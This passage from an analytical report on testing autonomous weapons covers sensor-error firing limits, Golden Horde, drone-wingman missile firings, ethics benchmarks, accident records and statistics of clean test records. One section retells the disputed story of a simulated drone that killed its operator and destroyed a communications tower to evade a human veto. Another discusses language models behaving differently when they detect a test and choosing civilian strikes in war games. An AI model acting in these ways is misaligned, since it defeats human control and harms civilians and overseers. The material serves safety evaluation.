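where b_friend and b_target are the bearings, or directions from the shooter, that the sensors report. The sensors get the target's bearing right but place the friendly aircraft 2° too far out. The program calculates a difference of 5° and the agent fires. It has followed its coded rule and broken the real one.

A tester who scores the shot from the agent's own log also finds 5° and passes it. Only an independent record of the friendly aircraft's position, such as one from a tracking system on the test range, shows the true 3°. If the error had gone the other way, the log would have shown 1° and the agent would have held fire, which would have been the right result, but partly by luck.

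One remedy is to add a margin to the coded limit. If the sensor error never exceeds 2°, a coded limit of 6° guarantees a true separation of at least 4°. But real sensor errors seldom have a fixed maximum. The table shows how often the agent would fire if the errors followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2°.

| True separation | Right answer | Fires with a 4° limit | Fires with a 6° limit |
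|---|---|---|---|
| 3° | Hold | 31% | 7% |
| 5° | May fire | 69% | 31% |
| 7° | May fire | 93% | 69% |

The wider limit prevents most of the forbidden shots at 3°, but it also makes the agent refuse more than two thirds of the permitted shots at 5°. Cutting the forbidden shots at 3° to one in a thousand would take a limit of about 9.2°. How many permitted shots to give up for that protection is a military decision, even if a programmer sets the limit.

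No safety margin protects a friendly aircraft that the software has misidentified as an enemy. American Patriot missile batteries shot down friendly jets in 2003 because of this kind of error.

The X-62A's mock dogfights used simulated weapons, and the testers identified the enemy before take-off. The agent decided only how to manoeuvre into a firing position, so these flights could test only geometric rules.

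### Golden Horde

AFRL gave software more control over targeting in Golden Horde, a programme that linked bombs by radio so that they could divide up targets after release. Engineers fitted Small Diameter Bombs with a radio, a processor and a seeker that homes in on GPS jammers. Before each flight, a mission planner loaded "rules of engagement" into the bombs. The software was also limited to an approved list of "plays", which are set group behaviours that it can switch on under stated conditions. People wrote the rules and released the bombs, and the software then matched bombs to targets.

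In the first test, on 15 December 2020, an F-16 dropped two bombs, which made radio contact and detected a jammer. Following preloaded rules, the software selected the two most important targets rather than the jammer. But because of what AFRL calls "an improper weapon software load", the new target positions never reached the bombs' navigation system, and both bombs hit a fail-safe point instead. An AFRL director still called the demonstration successful. Scott's *AFRL completes first Golden Horde collaborative weapon demonstration* more fairly called it a partial success.

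This failure is more informative than a clean run would have been, because it shows that an engagement test has to record both the software's choices and where the bombs land. A tester who checked only the choices would have passed the software, and the impact points alone would not have shown that the choices were right. The fail-safe worked, in that bombs without new guidance fell on a spot that a person had picked in advance. That spot stays empty on a test range, but in a war someone could walk into it after the planner has chosen it.

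The team corrected the software, checked it in simulations that included the real hardware, and dropped four bombs on 19 February 2021. The bombs identified a target that appeared during the test, assigned themselves to several targets and struck them at coordinated times (AFRL, 2021). On 25 May, two F-16s released six bombs over White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico. This time a ground station sent the bombs a new high-priority target in flight, so a person outside the group could redirect the bombs after release (AFRL, 2021). Eglin Air Force Base's *Golden Horde completes final test flight* reports that the bombs struck every planned target.

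AFRL uses "rules of engagement" to mean constraints that a mission planner loads beforehand. The one decision it describes in detail was about priority, in which the bombs passed over a jammer because another target mattered more. That doesn't show whether they would spare an ambulance because attacking it is forbidden. To test a prohibition, the range would need an object that looks like the most valuable target but is off limits under the rules. No such object appears in the published accounts of the three flights, and neither does a false target update, which would have tested whether the bombs accept orders only from authorized people.

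AFRL had meanwhile cancelled two further flight demonstrations with decoy missiles and moved the programme into a simulation called the Colosseum, where real weapons fly alongside virtual copies. In simulation, testers can put a forbidden object in a thousand different places without endangering anyone. But the virtual seeker has to make the same mistakes as the real one, or the test leaves out the sensor errors that caused the forbidden shot in the 3° example.

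### Missiles from uncrewed fighters

In July 2026, a Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) fired a live missile for the first time. The aircraft, a YFQ-44A built by the defence company Anduril, fired an AIM-120, a radar-guided air-to-air missile, at a "digital" target that existed only as data. An Anduril executive told Breaking Defense (*In first, Air Force fires live shot off CCA wingman drone*, 2026) that the company's software took in a target track, which is a running estimate of a target's position and motion. An operator then told the aircraft to attack, the executive said, and it fired "as instructed".

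The U.S. Air Force release *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* states that these aircraft "will not autonomously employ weapons" and that only a human operator decides whether to use a weapon. This fits Pentagon Directive 3000.09, which requires appropriate human judgement over the use of force. But the release also quotes General Dale White, who oversees the programme, as saying that the aircraft can "execute the weapon employment sequence autonomously within pilot-defined parameters".

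The two statements are compatible if the operator decides whether to attack and the software handles the steps that follow. The parameters determine how much is left to the software, but the release does not list them. For example, an operator might approve an attack and give the aircraft sixty seconds to find a good moment to fire. An airliner flying at 480 knots covers eight nautical miles in that time, so it could be well clear of the line of fire when the operator checks and in it when the missile is launched. A useful test would change the situation after approval and check whether the aircraft still fires.

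In November 2026 the other CCA design, General Atomics' YFQ-42A, fired an AIM-120 at a digital target over the Navy's China Lake range in California. D'Urso (2026), in *YFQ-42 Vengeance Becomes First CCA to Fire AMRAAM from Internal Weapons Bay*, explains that this was the first time a CCA had fired the missile from an internal bay, since the YFQ-44A carries its missiles under the wings. The division of labour between operator and aircraft was presumably the same, because the Air Force's rule about human operators covers the whole programme. Rogoway (2026), in *YFQ-42A Vengeance Fires Its First Missile*, quotes the service as saying that it had used earlier flights with inert missiles to check that the aircraft executed operators' commands "precisely".

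These firings are good evidence that an order travels from an operator through the aircraft to a missile, and that the missile leaves safely. In July the missile was also "tracking the target", according to General Ken Wilsbach, the Air Force chief of staff. The firings provide almost no evidence about telling a permitted target from a forbidden one. Testers define what a digital target is, so nobody can misidentify it, and the July shot took place in secluded airspace. Of the six cases in the answer key above, the firings resemble only the one in which shooting is allowed.

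Tests against physical targets add some of what was missing. In December 2025 the Australian air force used an uncrewed MQ-28 to hit a fighter-class target drone with an AIM-120, and Rogoway notes that Turkey has also test-fired a weapon from an uncrewed fighter. But in a range test, everyone has still agreed beforehand that the drone is the target.

### Emerald Flag

Flights became more complicated in autumn 2026. In October, the Air Force demonstrated control of a YFQ-44A drone from a crewed F-22 fighter, according to *F-22 directs YFQ-44A drone in airborne autonomy test* (Singsit, 2026). In November, *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers* (Stassis, 2026) reported that CCAs running Shield AI's software had flown in formation and carried out tactics for combat beyond visual range.

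Two aircraft of each CCA design then flew from Nevada to Florida at the start of December for Emerald Flag, an exercise that brings together many kinds of forces. Aviation Week's *USAF Autonomous Fighters Undergoing Biggest Test Yet* describes it as their largest evaluation so far. Trevithick and Altman (2026), in *USAF 'Fighter Drones' Fly Cross-Country To Their First Large Scale Exercise*, quote Lieutenant Colonel Lyndon Bartlett, director of operations in the unit preparing CCAs for service. Bartlett said in September that this would be the first live demonstration of the whole CCA "chain" and the first time CCAs joined older and newer crewed fighters in a practice attack on an enemy's air power. The CCA part of the exercise would be small. Bartlett expected to learn whether pilots come to trust the aircraft, and whether the radio and "the button I push to say 'target'" work.

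The Air Force had published no results by 3 December. The exercise should at least involve many friendly aircraft, which the missile firings did not, so testers could compare each CCA's record of which aircraft is where with the true positions. A working target button shows only that the right message reached the CCA. If the pilot presses it for the wrong track, a CCA that follows the command correctly will attack the wrong aircraft.

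### Measuring how hard a case is

An agent that gets 95% of easy cases right may be worse than one that gets 80% of hard cases right, so a fair comparison needs a measure of difficulty. DARPA set out to develop one in its Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values (ASIMOV) programme. Military operational values are the principles and standards that guide military personnel in their decisions. DARPA's *Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values* says the programme aims to give military testers a common language for describing how ethically difficult a scenario is and how well a system behaves in it. The contractors have to build simulations that generate many variants of a scenario at increasing levels of difficulty. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Wanted* notes that ASIMOV does not build weapons or the software that controls them.

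DARPA (2024) announced seven contracts that December, each for a different approach. One team, with researchers in Arizona and Australia, has a multiyear contract, according to Arizona State University's *ASU researchers awarded DARPA contract to develop framework for measuring ethical readiness* (2025).

*REBAR* (Diller, Barnes and colleagues, May 2026) describes a detailed example of such a benchmark. The DARPA-funded system turns broad principles, such as reliability and the ability to switch a system off, into 135 things a program can check in a simulation. A language model helps turn written scenarios into simulations and rate their difficulty. *REBAR* tested a small drone that searched an area for objects such as a mobile radar and reported them, but carried out no attacks.

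Each check has a difficulty from 0 to 100. For spotting vehicles, an example table rates the time of day, rain, fog and the drone's altitude separately, and the lowest rating becomes the difficulty. In a midday flight through heavy rain and fog, rain might rate 80, fog 70 and the light 10, so the difficulty would be 10. This is deliberately cautious, since a drone that succeeds gets credit only for the easiest condition it faced.

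The rule for combining scores is stranger, because a drone can raise its score by failing an easy check. If the drone passes several checks, its score is the difficulty of the easiest one it passed. A separate number, called confidence, is the share of checks passed. In an example from the paper, a drone faces checks with difficulties of 30, 50 and 80. In one run it passes all three and scores 30 with 100% confidence. In another it fails the easiest check and scores 50 with about 67% confidence. The average is a score of 40 with 83% confidence, compared with 30 and 100% if it had passed every check in both runs.

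Diller and colleagues acknowledge the effect and rely on the confidence figure to reveal the failure. That works only if people always read the two numbers together, which is hard to expect when a figure may end up on a briefing slide. Confidence is also a weak measure for weapons rules because it can hide how serious a failure is. If all 135 checks counted equally and the drone failed one, its confidence would be 99%, whether the failure was an untidy log or an attack on a friendly aircraft.

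Much of what the example table rates as ethical difficulty is difficulty in seeing. REBAR can also vary other conditions, including the number of bystanders, but its example of the hardest kind of scenario is a search for an object in cluttered surroundings on a rainy day. Some of the hardest decisions about force arise in perfect visibility, such as when a missile launcher is parked beside a hospital.

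A more convincing feature lets testers replace the drone's camera-based detection with the true positions of objects. In the 3° example, they would give the agent the correct bearing of the friendly aircraft and repeat the run. If the agent then held fire, the fault would lie in the sensors. If it still fired, the fault would lie in the rule or the software that applies it, which better sensors would not fix.

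*Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command* (2025) proposes testing how a virtual copy of an autonomous weapon balances force protection (keeping one's own side safe) against proportionality (the rule against excessive civilian harm). The paper assumes that the weapon recognises its targets correctly and scores both considerations reliably, then derives how much weight each should carry.

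The choice of weights can determine whether the system fires. In an invented example, firing scores 0.9 for force protection and 0.3 for proportionality, while holding fire scores 0.4 and 0.9. With equal weights, holding fire wins by 0.65 to 0.60. If force protection has a weight of 0.7 and proportionality 0.3, firing wins by 0.72 to 0.55. The paper suggests that an autonomous system could derive such weights for itself and then decide whether to fire. One legal objection is that the law forbids disproportionate attacks outright, whereas a weighted sum allows them if the gain in force protection is large enough. A tester would have to score proportionality as a limit that no other benefit can outweigh, and would still need a person to say where the limit is.

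### Language models in simulated command

Besides agents that fly aircraft, armed forces are trying out language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to suggest what to attack. A written exam could show whether such a model can state the law of armed conflict correctly, but testing whether it applies the law under pressure requires a simulation in which it makes decisions.

Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, ran 90 simulated crises set in three regions. GPT-4o, Gemini-2.5 and LLaMA-3.1, none of them adapted for military use, played nations in a conflict that developed over several turns, and chose their actions from a fixed catalogue. This design solves the labelling problem for one rule, distinction, which is the duty to attack only military targets. The researcher marks the civilian objects in the catalogue beforehand, so a program can count every decision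 to strike one as a breach.

All three models committed such breaches, at rates from 16.7% to 66.7%. LLaMA-3.1 chose an average of 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation and Gemini-2.5 chose 0.90. If each model ran a third of the simulations, LLaMA-3.1 chose 104 civilian strikes in total and Gemini-2.5 chose 27, a difference too large to be explained by a few unlucky runs. Drinkall also gave each attack a simulated value for civilian casualties, which averaged 28.4 for LLaMA-3.1 and 17.6 for Gemini-2.5.

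The average casualty value across the simulations also rose as the crises went on, from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones. A test that asks for one decision at the start of a crisis would have missed this. The increase does not measure the rate of breaches, because a more serious war can legally justify attacks that cause more casualties. Drinkall accepts that such decisions rarely have one right answer and does not claim to score the models against one. The count of civilian strikes is therefore a firmer result than the rise in casualty values.

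These results are hard to apply to a real headquarters, because newer models have replaced the three that Drinkall tested, and armed forces would adapt a model and give it their own orders. Drinkall does not claim to predict how such a system would behave. But the experiment shows that the choice of model can change the number of unlawful strikes several times over, so a result for one model cannot be assumed to hold for another.

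A model's choices may also depend on wording. A catalogue might offer "disable the power station" or "bomb the power station that supplies the hospital", and a model could choose differently although the act is the same. Testers can measure this by rewriting each scenario in several ways without changing its facts, then comparing the breach rates. To check whether a model behaves differently when it has signs that it is in a test, they can present the same orders once as a war game and once as live operations. A model that strikes civilian objects only in the war game may be treating the exercise as fiction, while one that does so only under live orders is far more dangerous than its test score suggests. Drinkall varied the region, which tests whether results carry over to another setting but not whether they depend on wording or on signs of a test.

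### The drone that killed its operator

The best-known simulation of an AI breaking its rules of engagement seems never to have taken place. In May 2023, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, then the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, spoke at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London. The society's summary of his talk described a simulated test in which a drone earned points for destroying anti-aircraft missile sites but needed a human operator's final permission to strike. According to the summary, the drone killed the operator when the operator refused permission. After its trainers penalised killing the operator, it destroyed the communications tower that carried the operator's orders.

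News organisations around the world repeated the story. The Air Force then denied running any such simulation. Hamilton told the society that he had misspoken and that the story was a "thought experiment" from outside the military, which the Air Force had never run. He added that the outcome was plausible.

The reported behavior is plausible for the same reason that a dogfighting agent learns to break the separation rule when the penalty is too small. But the summary left out everything a reader would need to check it, such as the name of the simulator, the software under test and the number of runs. The simulator would also have had to be peculiar. It would have had to include the operator and the tower as objects that the drone could attack, and let the drone fire at them without permission while requiring permission to fire at the missile sites. An agent like those in ACE could not have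 learned to attack its operator, because it received little more than the positions and movements of two aircraft.

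## Service records and accidents of fielded systems

Real accidents, unlike the one in the story about Hamilton's drone, leave wreckage and recorded data, and some lead to a public inquiry. They have exposed faults that testers had missed, as well as some that testers had found but nobody had fixed. The published findings below list no learned agent as a cause, but the accidents involve the same kinds of rules that such agents have to follow.

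### Auto GCAS

Auto GCAS, which pulls up a fighter that is about to hit the ground, has the strongest service record. The U.S. Air Force's Air Combat Command reports that testing ended in autumn 2010 after 103 flights and 1,670 automatic pull-ups without a failure. By 2016 more than 600 F-16s carried the system, and the F-35 received it in 2019.

The official count of pilots saved by the system was four in mid-2016. Hook and Skoog reported nine in a presentation made after the F-35 received the system, and by June 2023 Castrejon had reported 13 people and 12 aircraft saved. One of the first four was a pilot from an allied air force who lost consciousness during a training manoeuvre in May 2016. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the system took over and rolled the jet upright.

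To count an event as a save is to assume that the aircraft would otherwise have crashed. That assumption is very convincing when the pilot was unconscious. It is a little weaker when the pilot was conscious and might have pulled up at the last moment, but the system waits so long to act that few pilots could have done so.

Before the system entered service, an official quoted by DefenceTalk expected it to save 14 aircraft and 10 people over the remaining life of the Air Force's F-16s. In less than nine years, the count of saves reached 12 aircraft and 13 people. The forecast does not seem to have been too optimistic, although the comparison is rough because the count includes at least one allied pilot and may include F-35s.

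The service record of automatic ground collision avoidance is good evidence because the system has one fixed job, hundreds of aircraft have carried it for years, and the danger was well known beforehand. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* attributes 75% of F-16 deaths to flying a working aircraft into the ground, and says the system can prevent 98% of those deaths. If both figures are right, the system could prevent about 74% of all F-16 deaths.

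The 98% figure describes what the system can do, and the number of saves alone cannot confirm it. Thirteen saves and no failures would be consistent with the figure, but if thirteen equipped jets had also crashed fatally, the success rate would be 50%. Checking the figure would require the number of equipped aircraft that hit the ground anyway and the rate of such crashes per flight hour before and after 2014. Neither the laboratory's fact sheet nor Castrejon gives these numbers.

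A jet could still hit the ground while the system is working as designed. The system relies on GPS and a stored map of the terrain, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Congressional report commends AFRL for life-saving collision avoidance technology*. It also stands down at times, and pilots sometimes switch it off.

The number of unwanted pull-ups is also missing. In 2016, six years after the tests ended without a failure, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that a test squadron was still checking fixes for problems found in the field. The magazine did not say what the problems were. In June 2019 a test pilot flew an F-35C low over West Virginia to check for false warnings. Such faults depend on how pilots fly from day to day, which a test programme can only sample. A fault that appears once in a thousand flights would probably not appear in 103. If 600 aircraft each made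 100 flights a year, it would appear about 60 times a year.

This record does not carry over to a learned agent that developers retrain often. When engineers correct Auto GCAS, they know which instructions they have changed and can work out which earlier flights still count as evidence. Retraining can change every weight in a neural network at once, so nobody can say in advance which behaviour has stayed the same. Even the Auto GCAS record may not hold with an agent at the controls, because it comes from human pilots, who seldom mean to fly within two seconds of the ground. An agent that has learned to escape by diving low might trigger the system far more often, and from attitudes that no pilot would choose.

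### The crash of a YFQ-42A

General Atomics lost an aircraft to an error in new software, despite having millions of flight hours on an older version. On 6 April 2026, one of its YFQ-42A uncrewed fighters crashed shortly after taking off from the company's airport in the California desert. The crash destroyed the aircraft but injured nobody. *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026), which General Atomics published after a joint review with the Air Force, attributes the crash to "an autopilot miscalculation for the weight and center of gravity of the aircraft". Engineers changed the software, and the YFQ-42A flew again on 20 May.

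The autopilot handles the basics of flying, while the AI agent, separate "mission autonomy" software from Shield AI and Collins Aerospace, chooses the manoeuvres (Air & Space Forces Magazine, *YFQ-42A Collaborative Combat Aircraft Returns to Flight with Software Fix After Crash*, 2026). Every manoeuvre the agent chooses reaches the aircraft through the autopilot, so a faultless agent would not have protected the aircraft.

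*General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap* (Trimble, 2026) describes the new software as a "non-linear inversion autopilot". Software of this kind uses a model of the aircraft to calculate which control movements will produce the required motion. In level flight, lift has to equal weight. If the model's figure for the weight is 10% too low, the autopilot produces only 0.9 g, and the jet accelerates downward at about 1 metre per second squared until something corrects it. An error in the centre of gravity tips the nose up or down. Shortly after take-off, the jet has little height in which to recover. General Atomics' statement does not give the size of the error or the jet's path.

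The company's president, David Alexander, told Trimble that its standard autopilot had flown 9.3 million hours in nearly 700,000 sorties, on aircraft that do not manoeuvre hard. The new autopilot, built for tight turns at high g, had made about 43 flights. He spoke after flights had resumed, so it may have made fewer before the crash.

A ground test could have caught the fault if the software had a wrong starting value, because crews can weigh an aircraft and compare the result with the software's figure. An error that developed as fuel burned or moved between tanks would be harder to find, and would require a simulation with the real flight computer and a realistic fuel system. The published cause fits either kind of error.

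Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who oversees the Air Force's fighter purchases, defended the programme's pace in Defense One's *General Atomics resumes drone-wingman flights after mishap* (2026). He said the response to the crash supported a policy of accepting risk in testing "instead of operational risk". That is a reasonable policy for an uncrewed aircraft. By September the type was flying with crewed fighters (Trevithick, 2026, *General Atomics FQ-42A Vengeance CCA Now Flying Together With USAF Fighters*), and the same fault could then have endangered their pilots. But the crash shows only that this fault surfaced early, not how many others remain.

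### The Navy's drone boats

Two accidents in the summer of 2025 involved uncrewed boats that the US Navy was testing in California. On 23 June a support boat was towing one of these drones out of Channel Islands Harbor when the drone's engine started. The drone accelerated past the support boat and capsized it, throwing its captain into the water. Rescuers recovered the captain, who declined medical attention.

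DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat* reports that, according to the Naval Information Warfare Systems Command, a preliminary investigation found the drone had "received an inadvertent command that turned the engine on". The organization did not answer when DefenseScoop asked whether a person or a technical fault had sent the command.

Whichever hazard this was, testers could have looked for it at the dock by setting the boat up as if for towing, sending every command that can start the engine, and checking that the engine stayed off. The Have Leash analysts looked for the same kind of hazard in every signal in their design.

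The second accident happened in July off the California coast. One drone boat stalled, and another struck its side, went over its deck and landed back in the water. Dawn's *The US Navy is building a drone fleet to take on China* (2025), a Reuters report, describes videos of the collision and identifies the builders as Saronic and BlackSea. The Navy and both companies declined to comment. The report's only explanation of the cause comes from an unnamed person, and it cites no official finding.

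Without a known cause, outsiders cannot say which earlier test would have prevented the collision. But testers can easily reproduce the situation in simulation by stopping one boat without warning in front of another and measuring how close the second boat comes.

Both builders' boats have since done more demanding work. *Sea drones strike Iranian port in combat first for US* (Barrett, 2026) reports that three of Saronic's Corsair boats hit a submarine and ship maintenance facility in Iran in July 2026. The strike is poor evidence that the boats can avoid other boats, because the target was a fixed site in a port. The same month, the Navy confirmed that BlackSea's boat, the GARC, had taken part in its first live-fire exercise (Barrett, *US Navy deploys GARC uncrewed surface vessel in first live-fire training exercise*).

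Civil investigators published much more about a similar accident in August 2024, when a motor yacht on Lake Erie ran over a 16-foot drone boat that was collecting water samples for the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the drone was hard to detect and that its operators were not monitoring it properly (Schuler, 2026, *NTSB Calls for New Rules for Uncrewed Vessels After Lake Erie Collision*). The board made six recommendations and found no standard for how visible such boats must be or how they should avoid collisions (Swanson, 2026, *Lake Erie Accident Report Faults ‘Uncrewed Vessel’ Watchstanding*). A test in which every other crew knows where the drone is would not have revealed that it was hard to detect. The findings took more than two years, but other operators can now act on them.

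### Patriot in 2003

Patriot is a US Army air defence missile system. Its radar tracks objects in the sky, and its software classifies them by rules that engineers wrote, not rules learned from data. In semi-automatic mode, it fires only when an operator authorises the shot. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it.

During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot missiles shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen. In a third incident, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot mistook the battery for an enemy one and fired at it, causing no casualties.

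The first loss was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait in the early hours of 23 March, local time. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry. As the Tornado began its descent, its flight path matched the software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The criteria were broad enough to cover the many such missiles in use worldwide, but the inquiry thought they should have reflected only the threat from Iraq.

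Patriot also sent the Tornado an identification friend or foe (IFF) challenge, an electronic signal that a friendly aircraft should answer automatically, but received no answer. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, and fired in self-defence. The inquiry thought that if they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed. But the Army had trained them to react quickly and trust the system, and the training had not concentrated on recognising false alarms. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they lacked a full picture of the surrounding airspace.

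The Tornado's IFF had passed a check before the engines started, but the inquiry found no firm evidence that it responded to any challenge during the mission. The inquiry concluded that the IFF had a fault, probably in its power supply, and that the cockpit gave no warning of it. The officer who reviewed the inquiry recommended checking every aircraft's IFF again after take-off, which would have caught the fault if it was already present.

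American investigators found that the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had obeyed their rules of engagement and had not been negligent, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British inquiry listed those rules among the causes, and the defence minister Caplin (2004) told Parliament that they were "not sufficiently robust" to protect a friendly aircraft without working IFF. A test that scored only compliance with the rules would therefore have passed this engagement.

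**The F/A-18.** After the Tornado's loss, commanders kept the launchers on standby so that someone could recheck the target before any launch. Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist who worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, describes in *Patriot Wars* how this precaution failed on 2 April. Interference between radars produced a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. A battalion-level officer ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only to prepare, but the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The missile's seeker found a US Navy F/A-18 instead of a ballistic missile.

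According to a Washington Post article reproduced by the AI Incident Database, US Central Command instead said that operators at two batteries and a command centre had mistaken the jet for an Iraqi missile. Testers would need better tests of the classification rules if the jet was misclassified, but tests with several radars working close together if the cause was a false track. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of software in military accidents, supports Hawley's version and says the false-track fault would have been hard to find during development. In either case, the precaution of putting launchers on standby also needed testing, because it was safe only as long as nobody returned them to ready in automatic mode.

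### What testers knew before the shootdowns

Much of what went wrong was already known from tests and training exercises. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Secretary of Defense, found that the encrypted form of IFF had "performed very poorly" in the war, as it had in many training exercises. The panel was puzzled that nobody had properly fixed it. *Machine Failing* cites the defence analyst Paul Scharre's finding that operational tests had also revealed the risk of mistaking aircraft for anti-radiation missiles. The Army had neither corrected the fault nor included it in operators' training.

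Hawley had warned about the automatic mode in a 1992 paper, after reports of close calls in the first Gulf War. The same kinds of incident then occurred in operational tests. A more thorough test would not have helped if the Army did nothing with the result, and the same applies to testing AI agents.

The scale of the war also made rare errors likely. The Defense Science Board counted 41,000 coalition flights and about 60 Patriot batteries, so the batteries could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. At a rate of one dangerous mistake per million observations, five million observations would produce about five mistakes, while a few hundred passes on a test range would probably produce none.

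Patriot's friendly-fire rate depends on whether the losses are divided by engagements or by flights. Hawley counts two friendly aircraft among 11 engagements, or 18%. *Machine Failing* puts the rate at 25% because it includes the F-16 incident, in which Patriot did not fire. The two losses amount to about one in 20,000 of the 41,000 flights. The 18% figure is relevant to someone deciding whether to trust a Patriot that is about to fire, while the per-flight rate is relevant to a pilot about to take off. Patriot also engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, and the panel judged eight of those engagements successes and the ninth a probable success.

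The panel recommended giving operators more control. The Army changed the chain of decisions and began training crews to question the software. But Hawley reports that similar errors still occurred in tests of later software, especially when events did not go as planned. In 2017 the Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, was still asking for a flight test against an anti-radiation missile target to check the models and simulations.

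In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes, which had the Aegis air defence system, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. Three weeks later, in a report that *Machine Failing* quotes, congressional auditors found that crews in earlier Aegis tests could work out roughly where the simulated threats would come from, and when. Those tests therefore could not show how a crew would cope with an unexpected aircraft.

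### What the record leaves out

Most of these systems have had too few accidents to give a reliable failure rate. Near misses are usually more common and could help estimate it, but they have to be recorded. Hook and Skoog's design for Auto GCAS includes a function that automatically stores each event, so each time the system saves an aircraft, it in effect records a near miss.

Patriot's close calls in the first Gulf War, by contrast, are known only from anecdotes. *Machine Failing* reports that pilots feared flying near Patriot batteries because the radars locked on to them so often. If the Army had counted those lock-ons and recorded the reason for each, it would have had a warning before anyone died.

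Sometimes a near miss becomes public only because an accident happened at the same time. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18F over the Red Sea and narrowly missed another friendly jet. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) attributes the misidentification partly to a lack of joint training between the cruiser and the rest of its group.

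Secrecy further limits the public record. The Defense Science Board's full report on Patriot is classified, and its public summary says there was often too little data to establish exact causes. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether a missing explanation is classified or was never found.

Published inquiries can also focus on the wrong causes. *Machine Failing* argues that military boards tend to examine the crew and avoid how the system was designed and bought. This is the study's own thesis, but the official report on the Vincennes is consistent with it. By the study's count, the 153-page report refers to the ship's captain more than 70 times and never mentions RCA, the company that developed Aegis.

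## How much a clean test record proves

No published account mentions an accident while a learned agent was flying the X-62A. But an agent that fails fairly often can still pass a short series of trials by luck. If no trial has failed, a simple calculation gives the highest failure rate that is still plausible.

### From clean trials to a failure rate

Suppose an agent has the same unknown chance p of failing in every trial, and the result of one trial has no influence on the next. Its chance of passing n trials in a row is then (1 − p)ⁿ. An agent that fails half the time passes five in a row only about 3% of the time, so after five clean trials a rate that high is hard to believe. Statisticians usually rule out any rate that would have given a clean record less than a 5% chance. The highest rate left satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives

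p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. Statisticians say "with 95% confidence" that the rate is below this limit. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) explains that this means a clean record would have at most a 5% chance of occurring if the true rate were above the limit. That differs from a 95% probability that the rate is below the limit, which would also depend on what people had reason to believe before the trials.

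| Record | Clean trials | The failure rate could be as high as |
|---|---|---|
| Guardrails test points | 14 | 19% per test point |
| X-62A flights in ACE | 21 | 13% per flight |
| Have Remy test points, if all were clean | 100 | 3% per test point |
| Auto GCAS pull-ups in testing | 1,670 | 0.18% per pull-up |

The first two rows are clean only in a loose sense. In the flights by Singletary and colleagues, the jet stayed inside its altitude limits and geofence but not always inside its load-factor limits. For the 21 ACE flights, officials say only that no pilot had to use the safety switch.

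Search quotes Air Force test guidance that rates a one-in-ten chance of a mishap as high. Twenty-one clean flights are too few to rule out even that level of risk, which would take 29. Ruling out the medium level, one in ten thousand, would take about 30,000 clean flights.

The same formula works for rates per hour. Showing that an agent fails less than once in 100,000 flight hours takes about 300,000 hours without a failure, or ten years for a hundred aircraft that each fly 300 hours a year. A single failure raises the requirement to about 474,000 hours. The agent also has to be much better than the target to have a good chance of passing. An agent that averages one failure per 100,000 hours has a 5% chance of completing 300,000 hours without one, and an agent ten times safer would still fail about a quarter of such tests.

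### When the formula does not apply

The limit applies only to the kind of trial that produced the record. Suppose one real fight in twenty includes something that the test script always leaves out, such as an opponent who turns into the agent's path, and the agent fails in half of those fights. It will fail in 2.5% of real fights, yet it would get through a million scripted ones without a failure. The ACE dogfights started from agreed positions, against a pilot who had learned to keep a safe distance. The 13% limit therefore covers only further flights of that kind, and the failure rate in combat could be far higher.

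Civil aviation uses scripted flights for a more modest purpose. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025), a review, describes the testing of ACAS X, which warns airline pilots about nearby aircraft and tells them to climb or descend. Its developers flew 279 scripted encounters, which would put an upper limit of about 1.1% on the failure rate per encounter if none had shown a failure. But the review says such flights are not meant to show that a system is safe enough, because testers choose only encounters in which the aircraft stay safely apart. The developers used them to check their simulators and find faults. A later nine-month evaluation on ordinary flights across the United States still led to changes in the alerts and in the software that tracks other aircraft.

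The trials must also be independent. Have Remy's hundred or so test points took place on about six flights. If failures depend mainly on something that stays the same for a whole flight, such as the weather or a sensor's calibration, the test points amount to only six trials, and the limit rises from 3% to 39%.

Counting every decision as a trial does not lower the limit on the hourly failure rate. An agent that makes fifty decisions a second makes 180,000 an hour, or 3.8 million in 21 one-hour flights. The limit would be about 0.8 failures per million decisions, which is still 0.14 failures per hour. The calculation also assumes that decisions are independent, which is a poor assumption because successive decisions in one turn are closely related. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, call independence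 "only approximate, at best" even for separate decisions by a car's safety monitor.

*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) finds that when tests may not be independent, an assessor's confidence that software meets a failure limit can grow towards certainty if some of the tests fail. Presumably, an unbroken run of successes could come from tests that all repeat one another, while scattered failures are a sign that they don't.

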